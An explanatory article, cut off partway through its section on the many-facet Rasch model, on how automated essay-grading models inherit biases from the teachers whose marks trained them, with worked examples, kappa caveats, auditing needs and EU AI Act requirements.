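# Whether grading models learn the biases of the teachers who graded their training data, and how to find out

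## How teachers' grades are used to train a grading model

Automated grading uses a computer program to mark students' written work, from one-line answers to full essays. Researchers have built such programs since the 1960s. They usually collect work that people have already marked and fit a statistical model that predicts those marks. According to ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from a large American testing organisation, these models almost always predict a human rating.

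Suppose a school trains a model to mark next year's essays, using 5,000 essays that its five English teachers have already marked on a scale from 1 to 5. Each teacher marked about 1,000. One of them takes a mark off any essay written in a conversational style, with contractions and asides to the reader, although nothing in the school's rubric (its written marking criteria) concerns style. If a student then hands in a well-argued essay in that style, will the model take a mark off too, and how could the school find out when the only marks it can check the model against come from the same five teachers?

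### From marked essays to a model

A grading model is trained on pieces of work paired with the marks they received. The person who gave the mark is the grader ("rater" in the testing literature), and the mark is the label. The training set does not have to be enormous. Texas gathered 3,000 responses for the engine that marks its state tests and put them through two rounds of human scoring (The Texas Tribune, 2024).

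A program then turns each essay into numbers. In older systems, people choose what to count and call the results features. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, computed 108 features for essays from Estonia's trial national exams, including the number of missing commas, the variety of the vocabulary and the share of words that a spelling checker corrected. Features need not measure anything a teacher would call quality. ETS mentions some that record only whether a certain sequence of letters occurs. In newer systems, a neural network learns what to measure, and it is often a language model already trained on a lot of text. A chatty style affects the numbers in both kinds of system. For example, contractions are sequences of letters, which features can record.

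The model has parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine how much each feature counts towards the mark. The developer chooses a measure of error, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the total error over the training essays as small as it can. A common measure is the squared difference between the prediction and the label. If the label is 3, a prediction of 3.5 has an error of 0.25 and a prediction of 4 has an error of 1. Suppose the fifth teacher gave a chatty essay a 3, and the other four would have given it a 4. The label is 3, so a prediction of 3 has no error and a prediction of 4 has an error of 1, whether or not the 3 was fair. Whether the finished model also penalises chatty essays depends partly on how many graders do. Fine-tuning a language model on marked essays is the same procedure with far more parameters, often billions.

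Finally, the developer tests the model on labelled essays that weren't used to fit it. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) split 27,683 essays from a French certification test into 80% for training, 10% for validation, which usually means choosing between versions of a model, and 10% for testing. Testing on held-out essays can show that a model has merely memorised its training set, but it can't expose the harsh teacher's bias, because that teacher's marks are in the held-out portion too. A model that marks down chatty essays will match those marks better than one that doesn't.

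A trained model therefore learns its marking standard from the teachers' grades, and the rubric affects it only as far as the teachers followed it. ETS treats the quality of the human ratings as the upper limit on the quality of the model, and says that algorithms trained to predict those ratings will reflect any biases in the raters.

### Grading without training

A school can also skip the fitting and ask a general language model for a mark. In this approach, called zero-shot grading, the model receives the essay and instructions or a rubric, but no graded examples. Karjus and colleagues graded 1,545 Estonian essays this way. For each of nine criteria, they gave the model the exam task, a description of what earns 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, and the student's text, and told it to explain its reasoning before giving a mark.

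In zero-shot grading, where the model is given no teacher-graded examples, the standard comes partly from the rubric and partly from what the model learned in its general training. The influence of that training can be large. On the same ninth-grade essays, with the same prompt, one model averaged 3.66 points below the human graders and another 1.71 above them, on a 27-point scale. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model has no explicit connection to human ratings unless it has been fine-tuned on them. The school's harsh teacher therefore can't affect a zero-shot grade, but the preferences of the people whose writing and feedback were used to train the general model can.

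Few-shot grading is an intermediate method in which the prompt includes some graded essays but the model's parameters don't change. The grading standard is then a mixture of the rubric, the general model's tendencies and the examples, so it matters a good deal who graded the examples. If the school picks four examples and one is a chatty essay that the harsh teacher gave a 3, a quarter of the example grades reflect that teacher's standard.

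Vendors may sell all of these as "AI grading", and any of them can use a language model. Someone auditing a product should ask whether anyone adjusted the model's parameters to fit teachers' marks, and if so, whose. Such training changes how even the same underlying model behaves. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) compares one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after fine-tuning on graded essays. Without fine-tuning, its scores clustered at a few levels because it had not been trained on how the graders distributed theirs.

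### What can be wrong with a grader's marks

Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests, have long had names for the kinds of errors graders make. The definitions below mostly follow *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017), but the one for drift comes from ETS.

- Severity is how far a grader marks below other graders on work of the same quality. Its opposite is leniency. Two teachers mark the same 30 essays, and one averages 2.9 where the other averages 3.6. Specialists generally consider this the most widespread and damaging of the effects.
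- Bunching, or central tendency, is keeping to the middle of the scale. A teacher gives nearly everything a 3, so the best essay in the year gets a 4 and a hopeless one gets a 2.
- Halo is one impression colouring every criterion. A student argues movingly and gets full marks for punctuation too, with half the commas missing.
- Drift is a change in a grader's standard over time. An essay that would have earned a 3 on the first evening of marking earns a 4 in the third week.
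- Group bias is a difference in marks between student groups for work of equal quality. On a criterion that covers only the argument, a grader gives a 4 to a native speaker and a 3 to a student who makes the same case in second-language English.

The teacher who dislikes chatty essays fits none of these neatly. This teacher marks formal essays like everyone else, so their overall average may look only slightly low. Eckes uses "rater bias" for any harshness that varies with an identifiable aspect of the assessment, such as the student's group, the criterion or the type of task. A penalty for a style of writing is similar. If one group of students writes in that style more often than another, the penalty has the effect of group bias.

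Whether a school can detect a teacher's bias depends on how many other teachers share it. If one teacher of five takes marks off chatty essays, the school can catch this individual bias by having a colleague mark the same essays again, because the two sets of marks will differ. If all five do it, the bias is shared, and a second marking won't reveal it because both graders take off the same mark. ETS notes in a footnote that an error common to all raters produces no differences between their scores. Eckes likewise warns that graders can agree closely and still be inaccurate.

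Detecting a bias that graders share requires something besides their usual marks. The best available option is a set of reference scores, which several graders assign with extra care and without knowing the student, and which the developer keeps out of training. Wilkens and colleagues had such a set, with 961 essays each marked by between 9 and 55 graders. But if the reference graders also dislike chatty prose, their scores will contain the same penalty, however many graders there are.

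Some disagreement between teachers is legitimate. Graders of the Estonian essays have to judge whether a title is "captivating" and whether the vocabulary is "rich and unique", and competent teachers often differ over this in good faith. In Estonia's 2024 upper secondary exam, two experts marked each essay, and 8.5% of the 7,672 essays needed a third assessment, which the rules require when the first two scores differ by more than 30%. A difference is a bias when the teacher responds to something the assignment wasn't meant to reward. The school's rubric doesn't mention formal register, so the harsh teacher's deduction is a bias. If the rubric did include it, the teacher would only be weighting a real criterion heavily. If the rubric mentioned "appropriate tone", the department would have to decide what that meant before anyone could audit the grades, because statistics can't settle it.

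### Quadratic weighted kappa

To report how well a model matches its labels, researchers commonly use a single number, quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the disagreements between two sets of marks with those that chance would produce, and it squares each disagreement first, so that large ones count for more:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks for the same essay) ÷ (average squared difference when every mark in one set is paired with every mark in the other)

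A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value can also be negative. In one example, a teacher and two models grade six essays.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Model 1 is off by one mark on essay D and by one mark on essay F. Its squared differences add up to 2, or 0.33 per essay. Pairing each of the teacher's six marks with each of the model's six gives 36 pairs, and their average squared difference, 3, is the difference expected by chance. Kappa is 1 − 0.33/3, or 0.89. Model 2 is also off by two marks in total, but both are on essay F. Its squared differences add up to 4, or 0.67 per essay. The difference expected by chance is 2.67, so its kappa is 0.75.

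Suppose the teacher in the table is the harsh one and essay D is the chatty one. The teacher gave it a 3, but careful graders would have given it a 4, as Model 1 did. If Model 1 had copied the teacher's unfair 3, its kappa would have risen from 0.89 to 0.94. Because kappa measures agreement with the labels, a high kappa shows that a model grades well only if the labels are accurate.

Quadratic weighted kappa can also make grading look more consistent than it feels to a student. The two graders of the French essays reached 0.83, well above the 0.70 that developers often take as a minimum for a model, yet they gave the same level to only about half of the essays. Nearly all the rest were one level apart on a six-level scale. Ordinary kappa, which treats all disagreements equally, was 0.4 for the same pairs of marks. Comparing values from different schools or exams is also risky. *Quadratic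 Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed) shows that the measure can become unstable or misleading depending on the number of essays, how unevenly the marks are spread and the length of the scale.

### Where grading models are in use

Language tests were early users of automated scoring. Wilkens and colleagues list TOEFL and the GRE among the tests that have combined automated scores with human ones, and Karjus and colleagues describe the scoring of PTE Academic, Pearson's English test, as fully automated. Estonia plans to move its basic school exam onto computers in 2027 and is still testing automated marking. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and, among other requirements, makes them subject to data governance and human oversight.

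Texas is the best-documented case in schools. Its State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) include written answers in several subjects, and the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how they are scored. An engine trained on human scores first scores every English-language response. At least 25% then go to human scorers, including unusual answers and those on the border between two scores, and the human score is final. People score all the Spanish-language responses. Before using the engine on a question, the agency tests it on responses it has not processed. The engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and its scores must have a similar spread to theirs. An engine that had learned a bias shared by the scorers would pass both checks.

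The STAAR scoring engine is a trained model. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state on testing, told the Longview News-Journal (*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*) that it was "absolutely not the case" that people were casually putting answers into ChatGPT and asking for a score. State officials also stress that the engine does not learn from one response to the next, so it applies the standard it acquired in training to every student it marks.

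The engine was still in use in 2026, and schools had begun to challenge many of its scores. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, counted 64,489 requests to rescore written answers on the spring reading exams, up from 21,620 the year before and 2,758 in 2024. Human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores, and a computer had given the original score in 58% of those cases. Computers score roughly three-quarters of the written responses, so their share of the raised scores was, if anything, low. But this comparison is unreliable because districts choose which answers to send back. Also, by design, the answers originally scored by humans include the borderline ones, on which a second scorer is most likely to disagree.

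## How a teacher's bias passes into a model, and when it averages out

The teacher who dislikes chatty essays marked about 1,000 of the school's 5,000 training essays. How much of the teacher's penalty for chattiness the model learns depends on which essays the teacher marked and how well an essay's text predicts the penalty.

### The parts of a mark

A mark has four parts:

mark = quality − grader's severity − grader's group bias (if the student is in the group) + noise

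A teacher's mark is the quality of the work, minus the teacher's severity and any bias against the student's group, plus noise. Quality is the mark the work deserves under the rubric. Severity lowers all of a teacher's marks, while group bias lowers only one group's. Noise, such as the effect of the teacher's mood, raises some marks and lowers others without any pattern, and averages to zero. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, and the teacher has a severity of 0.5 and a bias of 1 against English learners. On average, this teacher gives the essay 3.5 if a native speaker wrote it and 2.5 if an English learner did.

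The group can be any set of students whom a grader treats differently. İlhan's description of rater bias includes marks that shift with a student's past performance, as well as with gender, age or culture. The formula also fits the penalty for chatty essays if we replace "the student is in the group" with "the essay is chatty".

### What training keeps

*Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions* (Zhang, Heffernan and Lan, 2023) reproduces some of the answers to a maths question on an American homework platform. In the question, a boy has spent $9 of his $12, and his sister Jessie correctly says that this is 0.75 of the money. One teacher gave the answer "Jessie is wrong" 0 out of 4, while a different teacher gave "Jessie is incorrect" 4 out of 4.

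A model that receives only the text has to score these two answers almost alike. If it predicts 0 for both, or 4 for both, one squared error is 0 and the other is 16, which average 8. Predicting 2 for both gives a squared error of 4 on each, the lowest possible average for a shared prediction. So the best prediction is the average of the two labels, even though neither teacher gave that mark.

This holds in general. Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, a textbook chapter, proves it by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into two terms:

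average squared error = (average label − prediction)² + spread of the labels around their average

The prediction affects only the first term, which is zero when the prediction equals the average label. The same reasoning applies to each kind of text separately, so a model that minimises squared error learns the average mark given the text. Applied to the four parts of a mark, this gives:

model's score = average quality − average severity − average group bias

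Each average is over the training essays that look the same to the model. Averaging removes the noise, which has a mean of zero, and leaves only the part of a bias that can be predicted from the text.

Suppose one of the five teachers marks everything a full point low, and the school shares out the essays at random. Every kind of essay then has the same one-in-five chance of reaching that teacher, so the model scores every essay 0.2 points low. The students' order doesn't change, and no group loses more than another.

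The quality term can produce gaps between groups even when teachers marked every training essay fairly. If the model can't measure how good an argument is, it will rely on whatever tends to accompany good arguments in those essays, perhaps long sentences. A student who argues well in short sentences will then lose marks.

### A penalty for dialect

Suppose one of the five teachers takes 1 point off any essay in a regional dialect, although the rubric doesn't ask for standard English. The other four mark such essays fairly. The training set contains 500 dialect essays, and the model can recognise the dialect from the text.

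If the biased teacher marked 50 of the 500 dialect essays, or 10%, the labels on those 500 essays are 0.1 too low on average, and the model takes about 0.1 off every dialect essay it scores. If the teacher marked 300 of them, or 60%, the model takes off about 0.6. If the school trained the model on that teacher's marks alone, it takes off the full 1.0. The teacher marked a fifth of the whole training set in both of the first two cases, so the size of the model's bias depends on the teacher's share of the dialect essays rather than of the whole set.

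Schools usually report whole marks, so a deduction of 0.1 can become a full mark when the program rounds the model's predictions. If those predictions are spread evenly between whole numbers, about one dialect essay in ten loses a full mark and the other nine lose nothing.

In this example the teacher was reacting to something on the page, but teachers who know their students can also react to who wrote the essay. Suppose a teacher takes a point off every essay by a student from a certain neighbourhood, even essays in standard English. The model isn't given addresses, but students from that neighbourhood use a particular verb form more than others do. If they wrote 70% of the essays that contain it, the model takes 0.7 of a point off every essay with that verb form.

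| Share of the group's essays that the biased teacher marked | Deduction if the text fully identifies the group | Deduction for every essay with the verb form |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The writers of the other 30% lose the same amount, although no teacher marked them down. In the middle row, suppose students from the neighbourhood wrote 1,000 of the 5,000 essays. The verb form appears in 1,000 essays, 700 of them by these students. Their other 300 essays are among the 4,000 without the verb form, and each of those 4,000 loses 0.6 × 300/4,000, or 0.045.

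In the teachers' marks, students from the neighbourhood lost 0.6 points on average and everyone else lost nothing. In the model's scores, students from the neighbourhood lose 0.31 on average and everyone else loses 0.07. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 0.6 to about 0.23, but the total deduction is still 600 points, and nearly half of it now falls on students the teacher wasn't biased against.

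Removing group membership from a model's inputs doesn't remove a bias against the group if other inputs reveal membership. For yes-or-no decisions, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves that a model trained to predict a biased person's decisions becomes harsher towards the group as that person does, provided that group membership is an input or the other inputs reveal it perfectly. If membership isn't an input and the other inputs reveal it only partly, the gap between groups can move in either direction, depending on whom the biased decisions affect and whom those people resemble.

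The main result of "Bias In, Bias Out?" is that a model trained on biased decisions can end up favoring the group those decisions were biased against. In the paper's example, police officers are readier to search African Americans for contraband, and a model learns from the searches to predict who is carrying any. Because the officers searched African Americans on weaker grounds, those searches found less, so the model rates African Americans as lower risks than it would have if the officers had been fair. The officers' bias affected who entered the data, but the label was a fact about the person searched. In grading, the label is the teacher's own judgment, so a model ordinarily learns the teacher's bias, and the paper's result is not evidence that grading models are safe. A reversal could occur if a university trained a model on the later results of students whom a biased admissions officer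 had let in.

### A severe teacher without prejudice

A model can also learn a group bias that no teacher has. Suppose one of the five teachers marks every essay 1 point too low. This teacher teaches the class for English learners, and teachers at this school mark mostly their own classes. The severe teacher marked 320 of the 400 essays by English learners (80%) and 680 of the other 4,600 (about 15%).

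Labels on the English learners' essays are therefore 0.8 too low on average, and labels on the rest are 0.15 too low. If the text shows which essays are by English learners, the model learns to score writing in their style 0.65 lower than other writing of the same quality. It will do the same next year, even to English learners in a lenient teacher's class. A check of the severe teacher's marks would find no prejudice, because this teacher is equally severe with English learners and native speakers.

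The harm comes from how the school assigned the work. If it had assigned the essays at random, every group would have lost 0.2 and the model would not have learned to penalise the English learners' style. If the most lenient teacher had marked the English learners' essays, the model would have favoured them. Random assignment doesn't remove the effect of prejudice, though. The teacher who penalises dialect would still mark about a fifth of the dialect essays, and the model would still take 0.2 off essays written in dialect.

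Psychometricians call the plan for assigning work to graders a rating design, and they have studied its effects for decades. *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* (Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer, 2001) tested how several simulated designs affected the accuracy of estimates of students' ability. The worst case for a grading model is a school where each teacher marks only their own class and nobody marks anything twice, because nobody can then tell from the marks alone whether a teacher is severe or a class is weak. Some overlap between graders solves this. One of the designs in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects* uses anchor performances, pieces of work that graders have in common.

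An essay's content can also indicate who graded it, even when nothing in it reveals the student's group. A teacher may assign a particular novel or teach every class the same opening formula. If that teacher grades harshly, the model can learn that essays on that novel get low marks, although they got them only because of who graded them.

There is indirect evidence that language models pick up this sort of clue. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained a model to recognise which paid worker had written each question in a test of common-sense knowledge. For the five most productive workers, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The clue is probably weaker in marked essays, because those workers wrote the texts themselves, while a teacher who marks an essay affects its text only through what they taught or assigned.

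### Names, class codes and past marks

Some biases barely affect a model that receives only text. Suppose a teacher dislikes a pupil named Daniel and takes a point off everything he writes. Daniel wrote 10 of the training essays, and 990 others look much like his. The model can't tell his essays from the others, so it takes about 0.01 points off all 1,000. If his writing were unusual enough to identify him, the model could learn to mark down his essays in particular.

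If the student's name is an input, the model can learn the full one-point bias in Daniel's grades. It can also learn to mark down students whose names are common in a group that the teachers mark down. Names may be included unintentionally, through a page header or an essay about the writer's family. A class code usually identifies the teacher who did the marking, so the model can also apply that teacher's severity to the whole class, whatever the students write.

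Past marks reflect the severity of the teacher who gave them, though they seem a safer input because good students tend to stay good. Suppose each student keeps the same teacher, and a model predicts a student's next mark from the last one and from whether the student is in the severe teacher's class. The school's average quality is 3, and a student's next essay is typically half as far from that average as the last one. Two students each got a 3 last time.

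| | Severe teacher's class | Another class |
|---|---|---|
| Last mark | 3 | 3 |
| Quality of the last essay | 4 | 3 |
| Likely quality of the next essay | 3.5 | 3 |
| Likely next mark | 2.5 | 3 |

The student in the severe class is the better writer, since they earned their 3 from a teacher who marks a point low. But the class code leads the model to predict a lower mark for that student, and the prediction is right, because the same teacher will be marking. Without the class code, and with equal numbers of such students in the two kinds of class, the model would predict 2.75 for both. It would then predict the marks less accurately but the quality more accurately, with the average squared error for quality falling from 0.5 to about 0.31.

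*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves a general version of this, using arrests as an imperfect measure of crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. The paper's rule is to leave out an input if, among cases that are alike on the other inputs, it goes up with the label and down with the truth, or the reverse. An extra input does no such harm if labels differ from the truth only by independent noise. A school can't apply the rule without some knowledge of true quality, which the teachers' marks don't supply.

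Teacher identifiers are a special case because they can either spread a bias or contain it. In the English-learner example, a model trained with the identifier of each essay's marker can learn to take 1 point off when the severe teacher is the marker and nothing off for the English learners' style. It can separate the two because the severe teacher marked some native speakers and other teachers marked some English learners. A new student then loses the full point if the school enters the severe teacher's identifier, but if the school enters the same value for everyone, the teacher's severity doesn't lower one group's grades more than another's.

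Zhang and colleagues told a model which teacher had marked each of 118,079 maths answers, with 203 teachers in all. In their best set of runs, agreement with the teachers' marks, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.617 without teacher identities. It rose to 0.628 when the model included fixed tendencies for each teacher, such as severity, and to 0.641 when those tendencies could vary with the question and answer. The second increase suggests that the teachers differed in what they rewarded as well as in how generous they were. Both gains are small, and they show only that the model predicted the teachers' marks more accurately.

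*Disentangling Learning from Judgment* (Borchers, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect in data from ASSISTments, a homework platform. Its models predicted whether 99 teachers would give an answer a high or a low mark. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a random high-marked answer above a random low-marked one, so guessing scores 0.5. A model given only the text of the answer scored 0.626, one given only the average of the teacher's past marks scored 0.799, and one given both scored 0.815.

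Severity explains only part of this difference. A teacher's average also reflects how able their students are, and the numerical summary of each text may have missed much of the mathematics. Still, in the experiment, including a teacher's past marks as an input greatly raised agreement with the labels, so a developer who looks only at agreement will want to keep them.

### What more graders can and can't fix

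Suppose the five teachers deduct 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 from dialect essays, an average of 0.4. Each deduction is this shared 0.4 plus an individual remainder, and the remainders (0.6, 0.1, 0, −0.3 and −0.4) add up to zero. If the school assigns the essays at random, the remainders cancel and the model deducts 0.4.

Individual remainders cancel more reliably when there are more graders of the same kind. If the remainders are typically about 0.5, their average is typically about 0.25 with 4 graders, 0.1 with 25 and 0.05 with 100. The shared 0.4 stays the same however many graders there are.

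Real marking seems to contain both a bias that teachers share and biases that differ between teachers. *The Long-Term Effects of Teachers' Gender Stereotypes* (2022) estimates a separate gender gap in marking for each teacher. The gaps vary considerably, though less in mathematics, perhaps because teachers there have less freedom to give partial credit. The average gap isn't zero. Taken at face value, it means that teachers on the whole mark against boys, but it could also reflect a difference in skills between boys and girls. A model trained on marks from many such teachers would keep the average gap and lose most of the variation.

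Some biases are shared by one kind of grader but not by all graders. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) models these biases in people who label texts online. If a school's graders all trained at the same college, hiring another from that college won't dilute the biases they learned there. Using a committee doesn't guarantee fair labels either. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) presents a formal model of biased labels, using the example of résumé scores that could come from a biased hiring manager or a committee of experts. In either case, some good candidates from one group are labeled bad, but no bad candidates are labeled good, so the errors can't cancel.

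A school can use more graders by spreading the essays over more people or by having several people mark each essay. With random assignment and plenty of essays, both lead to the same learned bias. If one teacher in five takes a point off for dialect, the average label on dialect essays is 0.2 points too low whether each essay gets one random marker or all five mark everything. Having several people mark each essay also reduces the noise in each label and limits the damage when assignment isn't random. In the main set of French essays that Wilkens and colleagues used, each grader typically determined half of an essay's score. In their more heavily marked set, one grader determined at most about 10%. A grader who marks 1 point too low therefore lowers the score by 0.5 points in the first set and by no more than about 0.1 in the second.

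Patz et al. (2002) point out that a statistician can also use several marks on the same essay to estimate how biased and how consistent each grader is, but that a school has to weigh this benefit against the cost.

Iverson's doctoral thesis, *Impact of Rater Bias on Essay Grade Population Invariance* (2017), used simulation to study how grader bias gets into the sample of marked essays that a developer would use to build a scoring model. The simulation varied the number of graders available, the number who contributed to each score and the bias of each grader. It also compared simple random sampling with two equal-allocation designs, which generally take the same number of essays from each category.

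Iverson measured how well the sampled scores recovered the students' true ability, which is known in a simulation. The equal-allocation designs recovered it better than simple random sampling. Some grader-related factors affected the results, but the amount of bias had no direct effect. The results also depended heavily on which of two mathematical models of grader bias generated the scores, because the two added very different amounts of error.

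This does not show that the amount of bias in training marks is unimportant, because Iverson trained no scoring model. The dialect penalty and the severe teacher do their harm when a model learns to connect a bias with a style of writing, and nothing in the study could learn that connection. The thesis is better evidence that a developer can lose accuracy through the choice of essays, before any training begins. Other researchers have trained real scoring engines on marks with known grader effects, as in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* (2018).

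### Where the arithmetic is only approximate

The deductions of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0 assume that the model is trained on plenty of essays, that its parameters are unconstrained and that it minimises squared error. Real models depart from all of these assumptions to some degree.

With few essays, random assignment may spread them unevenly among teachers. Suppose the training set has only 10 dialect essays, and each has a one-in-five chance of reaching the biased teacher. The expected penalty is 0.2. But about one time in nine, that teacher marks none of the 10 and the model learns no penalty. About one time in eight, the teacher marks at least 4 and the penalty is 0.4 or more. With 500 dialect essays, the penalty would nearly always fall between 0.16 and 0.24. A model's learned bias is therefore hardest to predict for small groups of students.

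No two essays are identical, so the model has to average over similar ones, and what counts as similar depends on the training method. Shalizi describes a simple method that predicts the average label of the nearest few training examples. With one neighbour, a dialect essay gets the same mark as the most similar essay, including the full 1-point penalty if the biased teacher marked that one. With 20 neighbours, the penalty is closer to the average, but some of the neighbours may not be dialect essays.

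If teachers mark down dialect and a model has no good measure of it, the model will penalize the most closely related feature it can measure. For example, the spelling-checker feature that Karjus and colleagues used could increase when students use dialect spellings, and students who simply spell badly would then receive the dialect penalty too.

Developers usually constrain a model's parameters so that it doesn't fit accidents in the training data. This is called regularisation, and a common form pulls every parameter towards zero. In a simple case, it works like adding imaginary essays on which the feature has no effect. Suppose the labels imply a dialect penalty of 0.6 and the regularisation is equivalent to 100 imaginary essays. With 50 real dialect essays, the model learns a penalty of 0.6 × 50/150, or 0.2. With 5,000, it learns 0.59. Regularisation therefore reduces a bias against a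 small group more than one against a large group. But it doesn't reliably protect small groups, because it also weakens anything the model might have learned about what good work from that group looks like. A model can even end up with a larger gap between groups than the one in its data.

The best single prediction also depends on which error the program minimises, as the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains in its section on supervised learning. If the program minimises the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the best prediction is the median label, the one in the middle when the labels are in order. Suppose all the dialect essays deserve a 4, but the biased teacher gives them a 3 and the others give them a 4. If the biased teacher marked 10% or even 40% of them, the median is 4 and the model learns no penalty. At 60%, the median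 is 3 and the model learns the full one-point penalty. Noise in the marks makes this change more gradual, but a minority's bias still affects the model less than it would under squared error, and a majority's bias affects it more.

Many grading models, including fine-tuned language models, instead learn a probability for each possible mark, usually by minimising an error called cross-entropy. In the 60% case, such a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a 3 and 0.4 to a 4. If the program reports the most likely mark, dialect writers lose the full point. If it reports the probability-weighted average, the score is 3.4, the same as with squared error. An auditor therefore needs to know both how the developer trained the model and how the program turns its probabilities into a mark.

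Zhang and colleagues compared squared error, cross-entropy and an error measure that penalises a wrong mark more the further it is from the right one. Without teacher identities, kappa was 0.615, 0.614 and 0.617, so the choice hardly affected agreement with the teachers. Two models can agree with the teachers equally well overall and still mark a small group's essays differently, because a few hundred dialect essays among thousands have little effect on overall kappa.

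## Measuring bias in the grades before training

A model can only inherit a bias that is already in the teachers' marks, so an auditor can start by checking the marks before anyone trains a model. How much the auditor can find depends mostly on what the school recorded during marking.

### The records an auditor needs

The basic record is a table with one row for each time a grader marked an essay, so an essay marked by two teachers has two rows. Each row lists the essay, the student, the grader, the date and the mark on each criterion (codes can replace names). A school that keeps only final marks loses most of this information. If it averages a 3 and a 4 into a 3.5, for example, the auditor can't tell which teacher was harsher.

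The auditor also needs to know whether the school assigned work to graders at random, by class or by the teachers' own choice. They need to know whether graders could see the student's name, and whether later graders could see earlier marks, since a grader who sees a 3 on the page may well give a 3 too. Some of the work must have marks from several graders. A check for group bias also requires each student's group, such as whether they are an English learner.

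Large testing programmes can keep records like these routinely. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) uses records from the 2017 English tests of about 1.7 million students in 11 American states and territories. Experts scored some answers in advance, and the scoring system mixed these in with the ordinary ones, so that they made up 5% of the total. A second grader independently scored 15% of the answers. The records also covered each grader's team, shift and days on the job. The study had 644,670 scores, by 1,329 graders, on answers with a known expert score, and the graders missed that score by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. It measured only the size of each miss, so it can show which graders were inaccurate but not which were harsh. An auditor with such records should also note whether each score was too high or too low.

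Public research datasets contain much less information. ASAP (Automated Student Assessment Prize), a widely used set of marked essays, has no grader identifiers, so researchers can't use it to find out whether a particular grader was severe, changed standards over time or marked one group down. It also has no data on student groups, as *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) points out. The newer ASAP 2.0 adds gender, race or ethnicity, disability, economic disadvantage and English-learner status for about 24,000 essays. Researchers can use these to calculate the gap between two groups' marks, but not how much of it comes from bias rather than differences in the quality of the work.

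Two anonymous marks per essay are enough to estimate how noisy the marking was. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses them to estimate the highest kappa that a perfect model could reach. In one simulation, on a scale from 0 to 10, graders typically missed the true score by about 2 points. Their kappa with each other was 0.68, while a model that knew every true score had a kappa of 0.89 with the average of their marks. The method doesn't use graders' identities, so it can't attribute errors to particular graders.

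### What EU law asks of the training data

European Union law will require many developers to examine the grades. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples, puts AI grading of tests, quizzes and exams in the AI Act's high-risk category if the results count towards a final evaluation. A tool that only searches teachers' past marks for odd patterns, and leaves any correction to a person, is exempt from the high-risk rules, even if they cover the model trained on those marks.

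The European Commission's *Article 10* currently requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Their data practices must also cover how they collected and labelled the data, what they assume the data measure, and any gaps that prevent compliance. In grading, the main assumption is that a teacher's mark measures the quality of the work. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, expressly includes labels in the data that should be as free of errors as possible. The article doesn't prescribe a statistical test or specify how large a bias is acceptable.

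For a high-risk system developed without training a model, these rules cover only the testing data. It is less clear how that applies to zero-shot grading, because zero-shot grading uses a general model that somebody trained.

None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and moved the date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date. Systems on the market by that date get a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design.

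A new article in the amended Act, 4a, also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why they needed them, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. A school that uses a grading system but didn't develop it may process such data under the same safeguards if the suspected bias is serious enough, though the article doesn't require it to look for bias. Because the data must be deleted, an auditor should plan from the start for any check that has to be repeated after a correction.

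### The many-facet Rasch model

Averages are a poor guide to severity, because a teacher with a low average may simply have had weak essays. The usual tool for separating the two is the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from the testing literature. A facet is anything that affects the mark, such as the student, the grader or the criterion. For each pair of neighbouring marks, say 3 and 4, the model is:

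log-odds of the higher mark = student's ability − criterion's difficulty − grader's severity − step

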